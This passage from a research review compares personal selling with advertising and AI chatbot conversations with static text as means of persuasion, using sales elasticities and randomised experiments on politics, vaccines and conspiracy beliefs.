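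The test measures which text a rater finds more persuasive. The raters had not written the posts, so the scores don't show whether the texts changed anyone's mind. Human replies are also a low standard of comparison, because most replies on the forum persuade nobody. A model could beat 90% of them and still fail to change most posters' minds. In the Zurich data, only 3% of human replies won a delta, and in the study of expressed values, 91.3% of users had never won one.

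## Personal selling compared with advertising

Marketing researchers have long used sales records to compare salespeople with advertisements. These records show purchases, which customers have to pay for, whereas a poster on ChangeMyView can award a delta for free. According to older averages from this research, a one per cent increase in selling effort raises sales almost three times as much as the same increase in advertising. Salespeople who say they adapt to their customers also tend to sell more. Most of this evidence is correlational, and much of personal selling's advantage may come from things other than conversation.

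### Adaptive selling

Barton Weitz, Harish Sujan and Mita Sujan set out the idea of adaptive selling in 1986. An adaptive seller changes her style or tactics to suit the situation, from one customer to the next or within a single conversation. Arndt, Rippé and Castleberry (2018) explain in *Any Questions?* that she must know how to recognise the type of customer she is facing and what to do when the conversation takes a particular turn.

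Suppose a man walks into a bicycle shop and asks for a light bicycle. The saleswoman asks what he will use it for, and he says he has to carry it up to a fourth-floor flat and ride it to the station. She had taken him for a racer, but now classes him as a commuter and shows him a folding bicycle. When he hesitates at the price, she stops talking about weight and asks what he pays for station parking.

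A shop with a good mailing list could promote a folding bicycle to commuters in one letter and send racers a different one. Only changing the approach after a customer hesitates requires a conversation, so only that part of adaptive selling corresponds to responsiveness. Research cited by Arndt and colleagues suggests that the best salespeople treat a sales call as a series of "if this, then that" choices, while others work through it in a fixed order, like a canvasser following an outline.

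In 1990 Rosann Spiro and Barton Weitz published ADAPTS, a questionnaire that measures how adaptive salespeople are. On questionnaires of this kind, respondents rate, for example, how easily a seller switches to another approach when the first one fails. Most later research relies on such ratings, usually the seller's own.

### Do adaptive sellers sell more?

Franke and Park (2006) combined 155 samples totaling more than 31,000 salespeople. They compared adaptive selling with customer orientation, meaning a seller's effort to help customers choose what suits them, and allowed for each salesperson's gender and experience.

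| Measure of performance | Did adaptive selling predict it? | Did customer orientation predict it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seller's own rating | Yes | Yes |
| Manager's rating | Yes | No |
| Objective measures, such as sales figures | Yes | No |

The sellers' own ratings, in the first row, are the weakest evidence, because salespeople who think highly of themselves will rate both their methods and their results highly. That may be why customer orientation predicted only those ratings. Adaptive selling also predicted the objective measures, so its link with performance can't be due only to sellers' high opinions of themselves.

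A pooled analysis of 268 studies found a moderate average correlation, 0.27, between salespeople's adaptiveness and their performance, which accounts for about 7% of the differences in performance. Knowledge of products and customers had a similar correlation with performance, at 0.28. *Customer-directed selling behaviors and performance* (2009) compared four questionnaires among 524 salespeople at three firms. The questionnaires on adaptive selling and general selling skills predicted performance best, and the combination of the two helped predict objective results.

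These are still correlations. A salesperson with a rich territory may have more freedom to experiment, and a talented one may adapt more and sell more for other reasons. The evidence is also less consistent than the averages suggest. *Adaptive Selling And Sales Performance*, a field study of retail salespeople, their customers and their managers, describes the belief in adaptability as popular but backed by little evidence, and leaves the value of adaptability in question.

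Arndt and colleagues studied 19 students on a sales course who made 62 calls on local businesses, selling cups and trinkets printed with the customer's logo. After each call, the student and the customer separately rated how adaptive the student had been. The two ratings were essentially unrelated (a correlation of 0.03). Students and customers agreed more about how well the student had asked questions (0.35), which a customer can observe directly.

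Neither party's rating of adaptiveness predicted the customer's intention to buy once the analysis included customer orientation. The customer's rating of the student's questions predicted it strongly, but the same person supplied both answers, so a customer who liked the student may have given high ratings on both. Only one customer placed an order, for $1,500. The students were beginners, and experience seems to make adaptation more effective, so professionals might do better. The disagreement between students and customers about adaptiveness is a bigger problem for the rest of this research, because if a buyer can't tell whether the seller adapted, the seller's own rating is a doubtful measure of responsiveness.

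### Elasticity

To compare selling with advertising, researchers use elasticity, the percentage change in sales that goes with a one per cent change in effort:

**elasticity = percentage change in sales ÷ percentage change in effort**

Suppose a company sells 10,000 folding bicycles a year. If its selling elasticity is 0.34, then 10% more selling effort raises sales by 3.4%, or 340 bicycles. If its advertising elasticity is 0.12, then 10% more advertising raises sales by 1.2%, or 120 bicycles. Effort can be measured by money spent, sales visits or the number of advertisements shown.

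Those two elasticities are averages from the best-known reviews. Albers, Mantrala and Sridhar (2010) collected 506 estimates for personal selling from 75 articles. The mean was 0.34, or about 0.31 after they adjusted for weaknesses in the original methods, and it was higher for new products than for established ones. Sethuraman, Tellis and Briesch (2011) averaged estimates for brand advertising from 56 studies published between 1960 and 2008. The average was 0.12 in the short term and 0.24 in the long term, which includes purchases made in later periods, so counting the delayed effects of advertising reduces the advantage of selling.

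More recent estimates for advertising are far lower. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) measured the effect of television advertising for 288 brands, using the same method for each instead of collecting published results. The typical elasticity was about 0.01, and for more than 80% of the brands an extra dollar of advertising lost money. Van Heerde and colleagues (2013) found similarly small elasticities for 150 packaged-goods brands in Britain, 0.002 in the short term and 0.013 in the long term.

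Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch (2025), in *Meta-analysis of advertising effectiveness*, offer an explanation for the gap between the old averages and the new figures. Researchers and journals prefer statistically significant results. A small, imprecise study reaches significance only if its estimate happens to be large, so the imprecise studies that get published tend to exaggerate. To correct for this, Korkames and colleagues fit a line through the published estimates:

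**reported elasticity = corrected elasticity + b × standard error**

The standard error measures how imprecise an estimate is, and b is the slope of the line relating reported elasticities to their standard errors. Without selection, b would be zero. For short-term advertising b was 1.9, and the corrected elasticity, the value the line predicts for a perfectly precise study, was 0.0008. A study with a standard error of 0.05 would therefore typically report an elasticity of about 0.096, roughly twice its standard error and about what it needs to count as significant.

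| Average | Short-term elasticity | Long-term elasticity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal selling, Albers and colleagues | 0.34 | not comparable |
| Advertising, Sethuraman and colleagues | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Advertising, Korkames and colleagues, simple average | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Advertising, Korkames and colleagues, corrected | 0.0008 | 0.03 |

The corrected figures are too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the long-term one is based on only 42 estimates. Korkames and colleagues put more trust in a range of 0.003 to 0.10 for particular circumstances, with internet advertising near the top of that range. For the bicycle company, a long-term elasticity of 0.03 means 30 extra bicycles instead of 120, and the short-term figure means less than one.

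The advertising figure of 0.0008 has been heavily corrected for selective publication and the selling figure of 0.34 has not, so the two do not show that a salesperson is 400 times as effective as an advertisement. If studies of selling were also published selectively, their average is too high as well. Comparing the older averages, in which selling is ahead by a factor of almost three, at least treats the two alike.

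### Why the gap overstates the power of conversation

Even accurate elasticities for personal selling and advertising would not show how much talking to a customer adds, because salespeople choose whom to visit. They drop unpromising prospects after a call or two and return to those who showed interest, while a television advertisement also reaches people who will never want the product.

Comparisons between markets can overstate the effect of personal selling because companies assign more salespeople where they expect more sales. Suppose a bicycle wholesaler has two salespeople in a city that buys 1,000 bicycles a year and one in a city that buys 500. A researcher comparing the cities would find that doubling the sales force goes with doubling sales, an elasticity of 1, even if the manager had assigned the salespeople by market size and they had no effect on sales. Statisticians call this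 problem endogeneity. *Generalizations on the effectiveness of pharmaceutical promotional expenditures* (2008), a meta-analysis of drug marketing, reports lower elasticities from studies that account for it. Advertisers also spend more where they expect to sell more, so estimates for advertising have the same bias, though it may not be equally large.

The drug industry allows a somewhat fairer comparison because the same companies promote the same kind of product to doctors and to patients. Promotion to doctors generally had the higher elasticity, though elasticities were modest overall. But doctors decide what to prescribe, while patients can only ask, and companies also promote drugs to doctors in ways other than visits from sales representatives.

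Besides talking to buyers, a salesperson can offer a discount, promise a delivery date, arrange a trial or sort out a fault in the last order. A buyer who signs because of a 10% discount has responded to the price. The salesperson also takes the order, so a customer whom an advertisement had already convinced may be counted among her sales.

Companies usually hire salespeople for expensive or complicated goods, which buyers have questions about, and use television advertising for products like soap. Part of the gap between personal selling and advertising may therefore reflect differences in the products.

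Finally, elasticity compares percentages, and one per cent of a sales force costs much more than one per cent of a small advertising budget. The relation is:

**extra sales per extra dollar = elasticity × total sales ÷ money already spent**

Whether the bicycle company should spend more on salespeople or on advertising depends heavily on which estimate of advertising elasticity it uses. Suppose it spends $2 million a year on salespeople and $500,000 on advertising. Spending 10 per cent more on salespeople costs $200,000 and sells 340 more bicycles, or about $590 per extra bicycle. Spending 10 per cent more on advertising costs $50,000 and sells 120 more, or about $420 each. Advertising is the better buy, although its elasticity is only a third as large. With the corrected long-term elasticity of 0.03, however, the same advertising sells only 30 more bicycles, at about $1,670 each, and the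 company should hire more salespeople.

Elasticities can help a company set its budgets, but they don't measure how much one visit changes one customer's mind. The bicycle company's 10% increase might buy 1,000 more sales visits or two million more glimpses of an advertisement. A visit could persuade far more people per contact than an advertisement does and still cost more per bicycle sold. Political campaigns face the same trade-off with canvassing.

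### Software that sells in conversation

Researchers can't easily separate the effect of a salesperson's talk from that of her discounts and her choice of customers. With software, a company can hold the price fixed and assign customers at random. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) did this before modern language models existed, in *Machines vs. Humans*, assigning more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from a chatbot or a human. When the company did not disclose that the caller was a chatbot, the chatbot sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed this before the conversation began, purchases fell by almost 80%.

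The calls were highly standardised, so the chatbot's success owed little to responsiveness. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and ended the call sooner. The fall in sales after disclosure suggests that people have to be willing to talk before a conversation can persuade them to buy.

*Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which a large online retailer added generative AI to seven parts of its business, including search, product descriptions and customer service. The effect on sales ranged from nothing to a rise of 16.3%, depending on how much the software added to what the retailer already did. The largest rise came from a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought. Prices were the same for everyone, so discounts can't explain the gain. Customers did not return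 more goods or leave worse ratings, as they might have if the chatbot had pushed them into purchases they regretted.

This is better evidence than the elasticities, because the experiment assigned the chatbot at random and measured purchases. But the shoppers were already looking at products on the site, so they are more like the likely buyers a salesperson chooses to visit than the audience of a television advertisement. The experiment also measured the value of adding a chatbot to a shop, which may come from the information it gives rather than from the dialogue. A shopper who asks whether a charger fits her phone and then buys it might also have bought it if the answer had been on the product page.

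## Separating conversation from dose, attention and self-selection

In 1942 the American government wanted households to eat more offal, because much of the better meat was going to the troops. The psychologist Kurt Lewin tried to persuade six groups of Red Cross volunteers, each of 13 to 17 women, to cook beef hearts, kidneys and sweetbreads. Three groups heard a lecture about vitamins, cost and the war effort, and took home recipes. The other three discussed what kept housewives from serving such meat, and the leader then asked for a show of hands from those willing to try one of the meats in the coming week. When the researchers checked later, 3% of the women who heard the lecture had served a meat new to them, compared with 32% of those in the discussion groups.

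Each meeting lasted about 45 minutes, so longer contact can't explain the difference. But the women in the discussion groups also made a decision and saw how many of their neighbours made the same one.

Edith Bennett separated the effect of discussion from that of making a decision in an experiment published in 1955, in which she asked psychology students at the University of Michigan to volunteer for research. Some students discussed the request in groups, some heard a lecture about it, and others had neither. She also varied whether students had to make a decision and how publicly they made it. Students who discussed the request were no more likely to volunteer than those who heard the lecture. Having to decide made students more likely to volunteer, whether or not the decision was public. Believing that most of the group agreed also made them more likely to volunteer.

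Bennett's results suggest that Lewin's discussions worked mainly through things a one-way message can also provide. A leaflet can include a request to decide on the spot and a count of the neighbours who already have. Later experiments on AI chatbots compared dialogue with text more directly. Text containing the same arguments as the conversation usually persuades about as well, but in the largest experiments a conversation was clearly more persuasive than a 200-word text.

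### Dose, attention and self-selection

A canvasser might win more support for the bus tax than a leaflet does simply because a ten-minute doorstep conversation can cover more facts and arguments.

Researchers can remove this difference in dose by equalising either time or content. Most people read faster than they can talk or type, so a text that takes as long as a conversation usually contains more, while one with the same content takes less time. Careful researchers therefore report both minutes and words.

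Conversation may also persuade more than broadcast messaging because a canvasser is harder to ignore than a leaflet. To control for attention, experimenters can keep a text on the screen for a minimum time and then ask questions about it, or give the control group a conversation on a neutral subject. These methods equalise attention only inside the experiment. For a campaign, holding people's attention may be one of the main benefits of conversation, even though it is a confound in a study of responsiveness.

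The third reason is self-selection, because people who agree to talk, or who stay to the end, may be easier to persuade. Researchers can account for differences in who agrees to talk by assigning people to a format only after they have agreed to take part, or by using placebo conversations, as canvassing researchers do. They need to check separately for dropout after assignment.

In an invented example, 200 drivers join a study of the bus tax. Half read a text and half have a chat, and 40% of each group supports the tax at the start. Neither format changes anybody's mind. All 100 readers finish, so 40% of them still support the tax at the end. In the chat group, 20 opponents find the chat irritating and quit. Of the 80 people left, 40 support the tax, or 50%. The ten-point difference between the groups comes entirely from the opponents who quit, although it looks like an effect of the chat.

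### The same arguments as a list and as a chat

Some of the earliest evidence from a chatbot comes from *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot* (Altay, Schwartz and colleagues, 2022). The team included Hugo Mercier, whose theory of reasoning predicts an advantage for dialogue. The team wrote rebuttals to the most common objections to genetically modified food. One group used a chatbot to choose the objections that concerned them and read the replies. Another group saw all the objections and replies at once. A third read a short statement that scientists agree the food is safe, and a fourth read an unrelated message.

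The rebuttals improved attitudes much more than the statement about scientific agreement did, and people with the most negative attitudes changed most. However, Altay and colleagues found no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive than the list.

The result helps explain when answering objections should matter. In the earlier example, the canvasser had an advantage because the leaflet had room for only two of the eight objections. A web page can answer all eight, and a reader can skim until she finds her own. The chatbot was also much less flexible than a canvasser, because participants chose from objections that the researchers had prepared. The study therefore compares two ways of finding the relevant answer, which is only a small part of what happens in a conversation.

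The second of two experiments in Walter (2025), *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, tried to move people towards the middle of a seven-point scale on whether the United States should admit fewer immigrants. One group chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o, another chatted with a human participant who held the opposite view and could earn a dollar for success, and a third read a list of arguments. The model and the human persuaders received that same list, word for word.

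All three groups ended closer to the middle, and the differences between them could be due to chance. Average movement was largest for the text and smallest for the human conversations, where it was not clearly different from zero. People who chatted with the AI enjoyed the experience more than the others did and felt that it addressed their individual concerns better, but this evidently didn't make them easier to persuade.

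The comparison with text may slightly understate what conversation adds, because readers saw all ten arguments, while the typical AI chat used only four and human persuaders typically used two. The experiment also had no untreated group, so some of the change in every group may have come from answering the same question twice. This weakens the evidence that any of the formats worked, but not the comparison between them.

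Walter also found that people who reported learning something new, or who trusted the source, moved further towards the middle. Enjoyment did not predict movement once he controlled for learning and trust. These are correlations among answers people gave after the treatment, so those who had changed their minds may have been more inclined to say they had learned something.

### Six turns against one message

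Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, set out to test the idea that people are persuaded more when they think harder about a message. Psychologists call this effort elaboration. Having to reply should increase it, so the researchers expected conversations to do better than single messages. They ran two experiments, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and one with 1,819 on whether the government should restrict what teachers say about politics. OpenAI's GPT-4 argued against the view that each participant had expressed beforehand, using one of four formats:

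- A generic message made the strongest case it could without any information about the reader.
- A tailored message used the reader's demographic details and political views.
- A direct conversation of six turns presented arguments and responded to the participant.
- A motivational interview of six turns drew on the participant's own experience and introduced no new arguments.

One control group read about board games, and another discussed them with the model for six turns. Their attitudes did not differ reliably, which suggests that chatting with the model did not shift political views by itself.

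The persuasive formats generally moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The generic message, the tailored message and the direct conversation had similar effects. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no reliable effect on attitudes. Argyle and colleagues had predicted that the motivational interview would have the largest effect, followed by the direct conversation, the tailored message and the generic message.

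The poor result for motivational interviewing is informative because that format was highly responsive but offered almost no new content. Its participants also had no particular wish to change, unlike many counselling clients.

The direct conversation and the tailored message both used the participant's background, so comparing them is the cleanest test of what dialogue adds. To check whether the formats made similar arguments, Argyle and colleagues had a model summarize everything the AI wrote to each participant in one sentence. The summaries overlapped heavily across formats, so the main arguments were similar, but a one-sentence summary can't show whether the conversation contained three supporting facts or ten.

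Few people dropped out, so self-selection is an unlikely explanation. Participants spent at most a few minutes on any of the formats. The result therefore applies to brief exchanges that participants had to complete, and Argyle and colleagues say longer conversations might produce different results.

Interaction may have had one benefit. In the experiment on teachers, both kinds of conversation made participants more willing to see their opponents as reasonable and worthy of respect, while the single messages did not do so reliably. Neither kind of conversation had this effect in the immigration experiment. The researchers suggest that the model often argued for tolerance when discussing schools, so the subject may have mattered more than the format.

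### A vaccine leaflet and a chatbot

Health researchers have a practical reason to make the same comparison, because health services already have leaflets. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children were eligible for the HPV vaccine but, as far as the parents knew, had not had it. HPV, or human papillomavirus, causes cervical and other cancers. On average, the parents rated their likelihood of vaccinating within a year at 27 out of 100.

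A computer assigned each parent to one of four groups. One group received no message. Another read information from their country's health authority, which was 589 to 680 words long and stayed on the screen for at least three minutes. The other two chatted with GPT-4o for at least three minutes. The model was given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating, so its answers could address that reason from the start. In one of these groups it replied in its usual style, often with long paragraphs and lists, and in the other it used no more than three sentences at a time.

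| Group | Words the parent could read, on average | Immediate effect on intention, in standard deviations (95% interval) | Share who gave a final answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No message | none | comparison group | 90% |
| Official information | 589 to 680, depending on country | 0.53 (0.36 to 0.70) | 87% |
| Chatbot, usual style | 821 | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | 81% |
| Chatbot, short replies | 373 | 0.33 (0.17 to 0.49) | 81% |

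The official information did at least as well as either chatbot. The chatbot with short replies had the smallest effect and also gave parents the least to read, which is consistent with an effect of dose. But the intervals overlap, and the two chatbots differed in style as well as length.

Dropout may have made the chatbots look more effective than they were. Of the parents who began the session, 39 and 33 left the two chatbot groups before answering the main question, compared with nine in the leaflet group and 11 in the group with no message. If the parents who left were the most hesitant, the chatbots' true effects are smaller than the figures in the table. Sehgal and colleagues estimated the missing answers from what they knew about each parent and, in a separate check, gave more weight to people who resembled those who had left. Their conclusions held, but neither method can correct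 for unmeasured differences between the parents who left and those who stayed.

After 45 days, neither chatbot group was more willing to vaccinate than the group that received no message, while the official information still had a modest effect. Only 893 of the 1,297 parents answered that survey. None of the formats increased the number of parents who reported that their child had been vaccinated.

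The earlier French trial in maternity wards had the opposite result, but it did not match the midwife's interview and the leaflet for time or attention. Sehgal and colleagues also cite two trials in China in which chatbots increased pneumonia vaccination or HIV testing. Those chatbots were part of a health service, so they may have worked by making it easier to get vaccinated or tested as well as by changing minds.

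### Nine minutes against 200 words

The best evidence that dialogue has an advantage comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They ran three experiments on British political issues with 76,977 adults and 19 language models. In the first and third, some people talked with a model and others read a persuasive message of about 200 words written by the same model. Both groups then rated their agreement with the relevant political position from 0 to 100.

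Hackenburg and colleagues found that the conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points further than the text, a 41% advantage. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. Both differences are far larger than chance would be likely to produce.

The outcome was each person's opinion after the treatment, not the change they reported. Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* includes a clarification from Ben Tappin, one of the researchers, that the researchers compared the average final opinions of randomly assigned groups and used the earlier answers only to make the estimate more precise. Because of the random assignment, people who like talking to chatbots could not choose the conversation.

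The comparison does not equalise dose. Across the experiments, the conversations lasted an average of nine minutes and seven turns, while a person who reads 200 words a minute would finish the text in one minute. Participants received their fixed payment after two turns and could then choose how much longer to continue, which suggests that the conversations held their attention. But comparing people who left early with those who stayed can't show the effect of extra turns, because those who stayed may have been more open to the argument.

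### Points per minute

The reported figures are enough for a rough calculation of what the extra time bought. If an advantage of 2.94 points is 41% of the text's effect, then:

**effect of the text = 2.94 ÷ 0.41 = 7.2 points**

The same calculation for GPT-4.5 gives 3.60 ÷ 0.52, or 6.9 points, which matches Hackenburg and colleagues' figure. For GPT-4o, they state 6.1 points instead of the calculated 7.2. An advantage of 2.94 points over 6.1 would be 48%, so one of the three published numbers appears to be wrong or to come from a different calculation. The table uses 7.2. Only its first two rows are reported results, and the rest are calculated using an assumed reading time of one minute and the nine-minute average for both models.

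| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation's advantage over the text, in points | 2.94 | 3.60 |
| Advantage as a share of the text's effect | 41% | 52% |
| Effect of the text, in points | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| Effect of the conversation, in points | 10.1 | 10.5 |
| Points per minute, text | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| Points per minute, conversation | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Points per extra minute of conversation | 0.37 | 0.45 |

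The text had about two thirds of the conversation's effect in a ninth of the time. Using the stated figure of 6.1 points for GPT-4o lowers the conversation's effect to 9.0 points, or 1.0 per minute, but the pattern is the same.

A campaign that could buy nine minutes of attention might therefore do better with nine readers than with one conversation. Nine readers who each move 7.2 points move 65 points in total, over six times the 10.1 points from one person who talks to GPT-4o. This assumes that nine readers cost no more to find than one person willing to talk, and that they read the whole text.

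These rates don't show that text would persuade more than conversation if both lasted nine minutes. The first minute of persuasion probably has the largest effect, because the reader sees the best argument first and has the most room to change their mind. Nobody would expect nine short texts to shift a person by 65 points. A fair test would compare the conversation with a nine-minute text, or with a text that has the same content, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test either.

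### Two smaller comparisons

In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin and Kleinman (2025) ran the comparison on Telegram, a messaging service, instead of a survey page. Their 200 participants answered five yes-or-no questions in Hebrew about Israeli policy, such as whether to tax fatty food. They then discussed the questions with a person or a bot based on GPT-4, or read one paragraph per question, written by a person or a bot. The conversations had no set length, and either side could send several messages in a row.

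Participants changed 19.2% of their answers after chatting with the bot and 18.4% after reading its paragraphs, compared with 23.6% and 21.2% for human partners. None of the differences was statistically significant, but each group had only 50 people. Even if each person's five answers were independent, the difference between the two bot groups would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

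The measure is also a poor guide to persuasion. It counts any changed answer, including one that moves away from the partner's view, and there was no untreated group to show how many answers people change without discussion. Some participants already agreed with their partner, so there was nothing to persuade them of. However, Havin and Kleinman report that initial disagreement often led people to revise their answers, particularly in live conversations and with bots, which gives some reason to think people were responding to their partner.

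Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, controlled content more strictly. They gave 43 people the case for recycling or public transport as an essay, a chat or a text-based adventure game. Every version contained the same five arguments with the same five facts, and software checked that the chatbot and the game had presented all five before participants could finish.

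In the chat group, 11 of 14 people said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 4 of 14 in the essay group. The chat was not reliably better than the essay at changing people's intentions or their belief that recycling or public transport works. A day later, the chat group remembered an average of 2.9 of the five facts and the essay group remembered 2.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

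The chats and the essay had equal content, but the chats lasted nearly ten minutes on average, while readers could finish the essay much sooner. People also judged their own change after the session, and someone who has just talked about recycling for ten minutes may naturally say that it matters more to her. With 14 people in each group, the study can't show whether the format or the extra time made the difference.

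### Why the experiments disagree

The table compares the AI experiments by what they held equal. "Ahead" means a difference larger than chance would usually produce.

| Experiment | Same arguments in both formats? | Same time? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altay and colleagues | Yes, though chatbot users chose which to read | No | No detectable difference |
| Argyle and colleagues | Same main argument | No, but all formats were short | No detectable difference |
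| Walter | Same list available, text showed all of it | No | No detectable difference |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Similar subject, different wording | Same minimum | No advantage for the chatbots |
| Havin and Kleinman | Not matched | No | No detectable difference |
| Alavi and colleagues | Yes | No, the chat took longer | Chat ahead on one of three self-ratings |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Not matched | No, about nine minutes against one | Conversation ahead by 2.94 and 3.60 points |

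Unequal content fits this pattern well, since dialogue had its clearest advantage where the text was shortest compared with the conversation. GPT-4o wrote an average of 821 words in the vaccine chats, and the chatbot in the recycling study wrote 534 words in just under ten minutes, even with brief replies. If the chats about British politics were similar, participants read at least two and a half times as much as those who received the text. They may also have received more factual claims, which were associated with larger effects across the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

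Sample size is a competing explanation. Argyle and colleagues had just over 300 people in each group and estimate that they could detect differences larger than about 1.5 points. Their formats moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points, so the 41% to 52% advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found would be only 1.0 to 2.1 points, which they could easily have missed. Their finding rules out a conversation being twice as persuasive as a text, but not an advantage of 41% to 52%.

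The vaccine trial is harder to explain in this way. The official information had an effect of 0.53 standard deviations, so a chatbot with a 41% advantage should have reached about 0.75. The better chatbot reached 0.48, and the top of its interval is 0.65. The estimate for the information is also uncertain, but a 41% advantage is unlikely even after allowing for that. In Walter's experiment, the text also did slightly better than the AI chat, so the smaller studies don't look like a set of chatbot advantages that fell just short of statistical significance.

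Differences between models explain little, because Walter and Sehgal and colleagues used versions of GPT-4o, the model that produced the 2.94-point advantage in Britain. The instructions did differ, since Hackenburg and colleagues assigned their models one of eight persuasion strategies.

The choice of topic may matter more. Many Americans have heard the arguments about immigration and may have little to gain from asking for more. The British experiments covered a much wider range of issues, and participants who knew little about an issue could ask about whatever they didn't understand. But many people also have questions about genetically modified food and the HPV vaccine, and conversation had no advantage in those experiments, both of which gave readers a fairly full answer in print.

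The goals also differed. Walter wanted to bring people to the middle, so his participants could agree with part of what they read without changing sides. The parents in the vaccine trial rated a future decision about their own child, which may be harder to change through conversation than an opinion about national policy. No experiment has varied these features together, so their separate contributions are unknown.

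Unequal content is the most likely main reason for the disagreement, though nobody has tested this directly. It doesn't make the British result wrong, because conversation is a natural way to get people through more material. Many people who would talk for nine minutes would not read for that long. But with unequal content, the result is evidence about the combined effect of talk, time and information, and doesn't isolate the effect of responsiveness.

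### How to isolate responsiveness

A better experiment would begin with people who had agreed to either format and assign them at random to one of three groups. The first group would chat with an AI. Each person in the second group would read what the AI had written to someone in the first group who had discussed the same issue and started with a similar opinion. The text would stay on the screen for as long as that chat had lasted. Both groups would therefore receive the same words for the same time, but the second group would read replies to somebody else's objections.

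The third group would chat with a program that asked for replies but sent its next prepared argument whatever the person typed. A difference between this group and the readers would show the effect of taking turns, which might arise because typing an answer keeps people alert. A difference between this group and the ordinary chat group would show the effect of the AI using people's answers.

The researchers would also need to ask everyone they had assigned for a final opinion, including those who abandon the chat, and count them all in the results. The program that ignored replies would probably annoy people, and if those who disagreed left first and were not counted, the experiment would understate the value of responsiveness. In the vaccine trial, even the responsive chatbots had more parents drop out than the leaflet did.

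## What makes conversation with AI persuasive

No experiment has isolated the effect of responsiveness, but researchers have changed other features of AI conversations one at a time. In nearly all of these studies, factual argument matters most. Telling a chatbot to persuade without facts cut its effect by about two thirds in one experiment, while giving chatbots personal details about the other person added very little in another. The best AI systems are more persuasive than trained people in typed conversation, but they lose this advantage when they have to write as briefly and slowly as people do.

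### Answering a believer's own evidence

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested whether a chatbot could weaken belief in conspiracy theories by responding to the evidence each person gave. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why they believed it. Software condensed the description into one statement, which they rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then received their reasons and argued against the theory in a three-round conversation that took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group discussed a neutral subject with the same model.

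Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and 12.3 points more in the other. The effect in the first experiment had not faded when the researchers contacted participants again two months later.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. *Science* later attached an expression of concern to the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently between the manuscript and the published analysis. The researchers say the findings survive a reanalysis, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data covering 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, still estimating the reduction at about 20%. Stronger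 support comes from new experiments in which the same team repeated the treatment on new participants.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested several explanations for the effect. The facts might persuade people, people might defer to a machine they regard as neutral, or they might respond to a friendly exchange in which nobody judges them. The researchers had 1,290 believers chat with different versions of the chatbot, most of which differed from the original in one feature.

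| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) |
| Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) |
| Exchange presented as a debate | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) |
| Participants told that the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) |
| Chatbot told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) |

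Only the version without facts did reliably worse than the original. Two other versions changed how the researchers measured belief and gave results close to the original, so the measurement probably did not create the effect.

The chatbot version without facts still told people that their theory was false. It also used far more stories and metaphors than the original, and more often asked people to think about the harm their belief might do to others. The experiment therefore compares facts with stories and moral appeals, and it shows that the chatbot's stories could not replace evidence.

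The other comparisons are less precise than they may appear in the table. Each could reliably detect only a difference of about six or seven points or more, which is over half of the original effect. If a friendly tone accounted for a fifth of the effect, the experiment would probably not have detected it.

In a second experiment, with 903 people, belief fell by 14.6 points among those who had a dialogue with the newer GPT-5.2, by 11.8 points among those who read a single message the model had written in answer to their reasons, and by 1.4 points among those who had a conversation on an unrelated subject. Relative to the unrelated conversation, the single message had about 79% of the dialogue's effect (58% to 101%). More people abandoned the dialogue (5.1%) than the message (0.8%). If everyone who left is counted as unchanged, the gap narrows slightly, with belief falling by 12.5 points for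 the dialogue and 10.3 for the message.

People could not reply to the tailored message, but unlike a printed fact sheet, it responded to reasons they had already given the model. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports experiments run just after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Dialogues reduced conspiracy beliefs about these events compared with control groups that discussed an irrelevant topic or read a static fact sheet. The first response to a person's own reasons may therefore matter more than the later turns, but no experiment has directly compared a fact sheet, a tailored message and a dialogue.

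Costello and colleagues found no sign that the dialogues were less persuasive for people who already knew the counterarguments, which suggests that the dialogues did not work only by telling people things they had never heard. However, people who had found earlier counterarguments weak did change their minds less, perhaps because they are harder to convince in general.

### Trust in the chatbot

AI is more persuasive to people who trust it more, but the difference is modest. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments and found that each extra point on a seven-point scale of trust in AI was associated with a further 2.1-point fall in belief. Even participants with fairly low trust changed by 10.7 points more than the control group.

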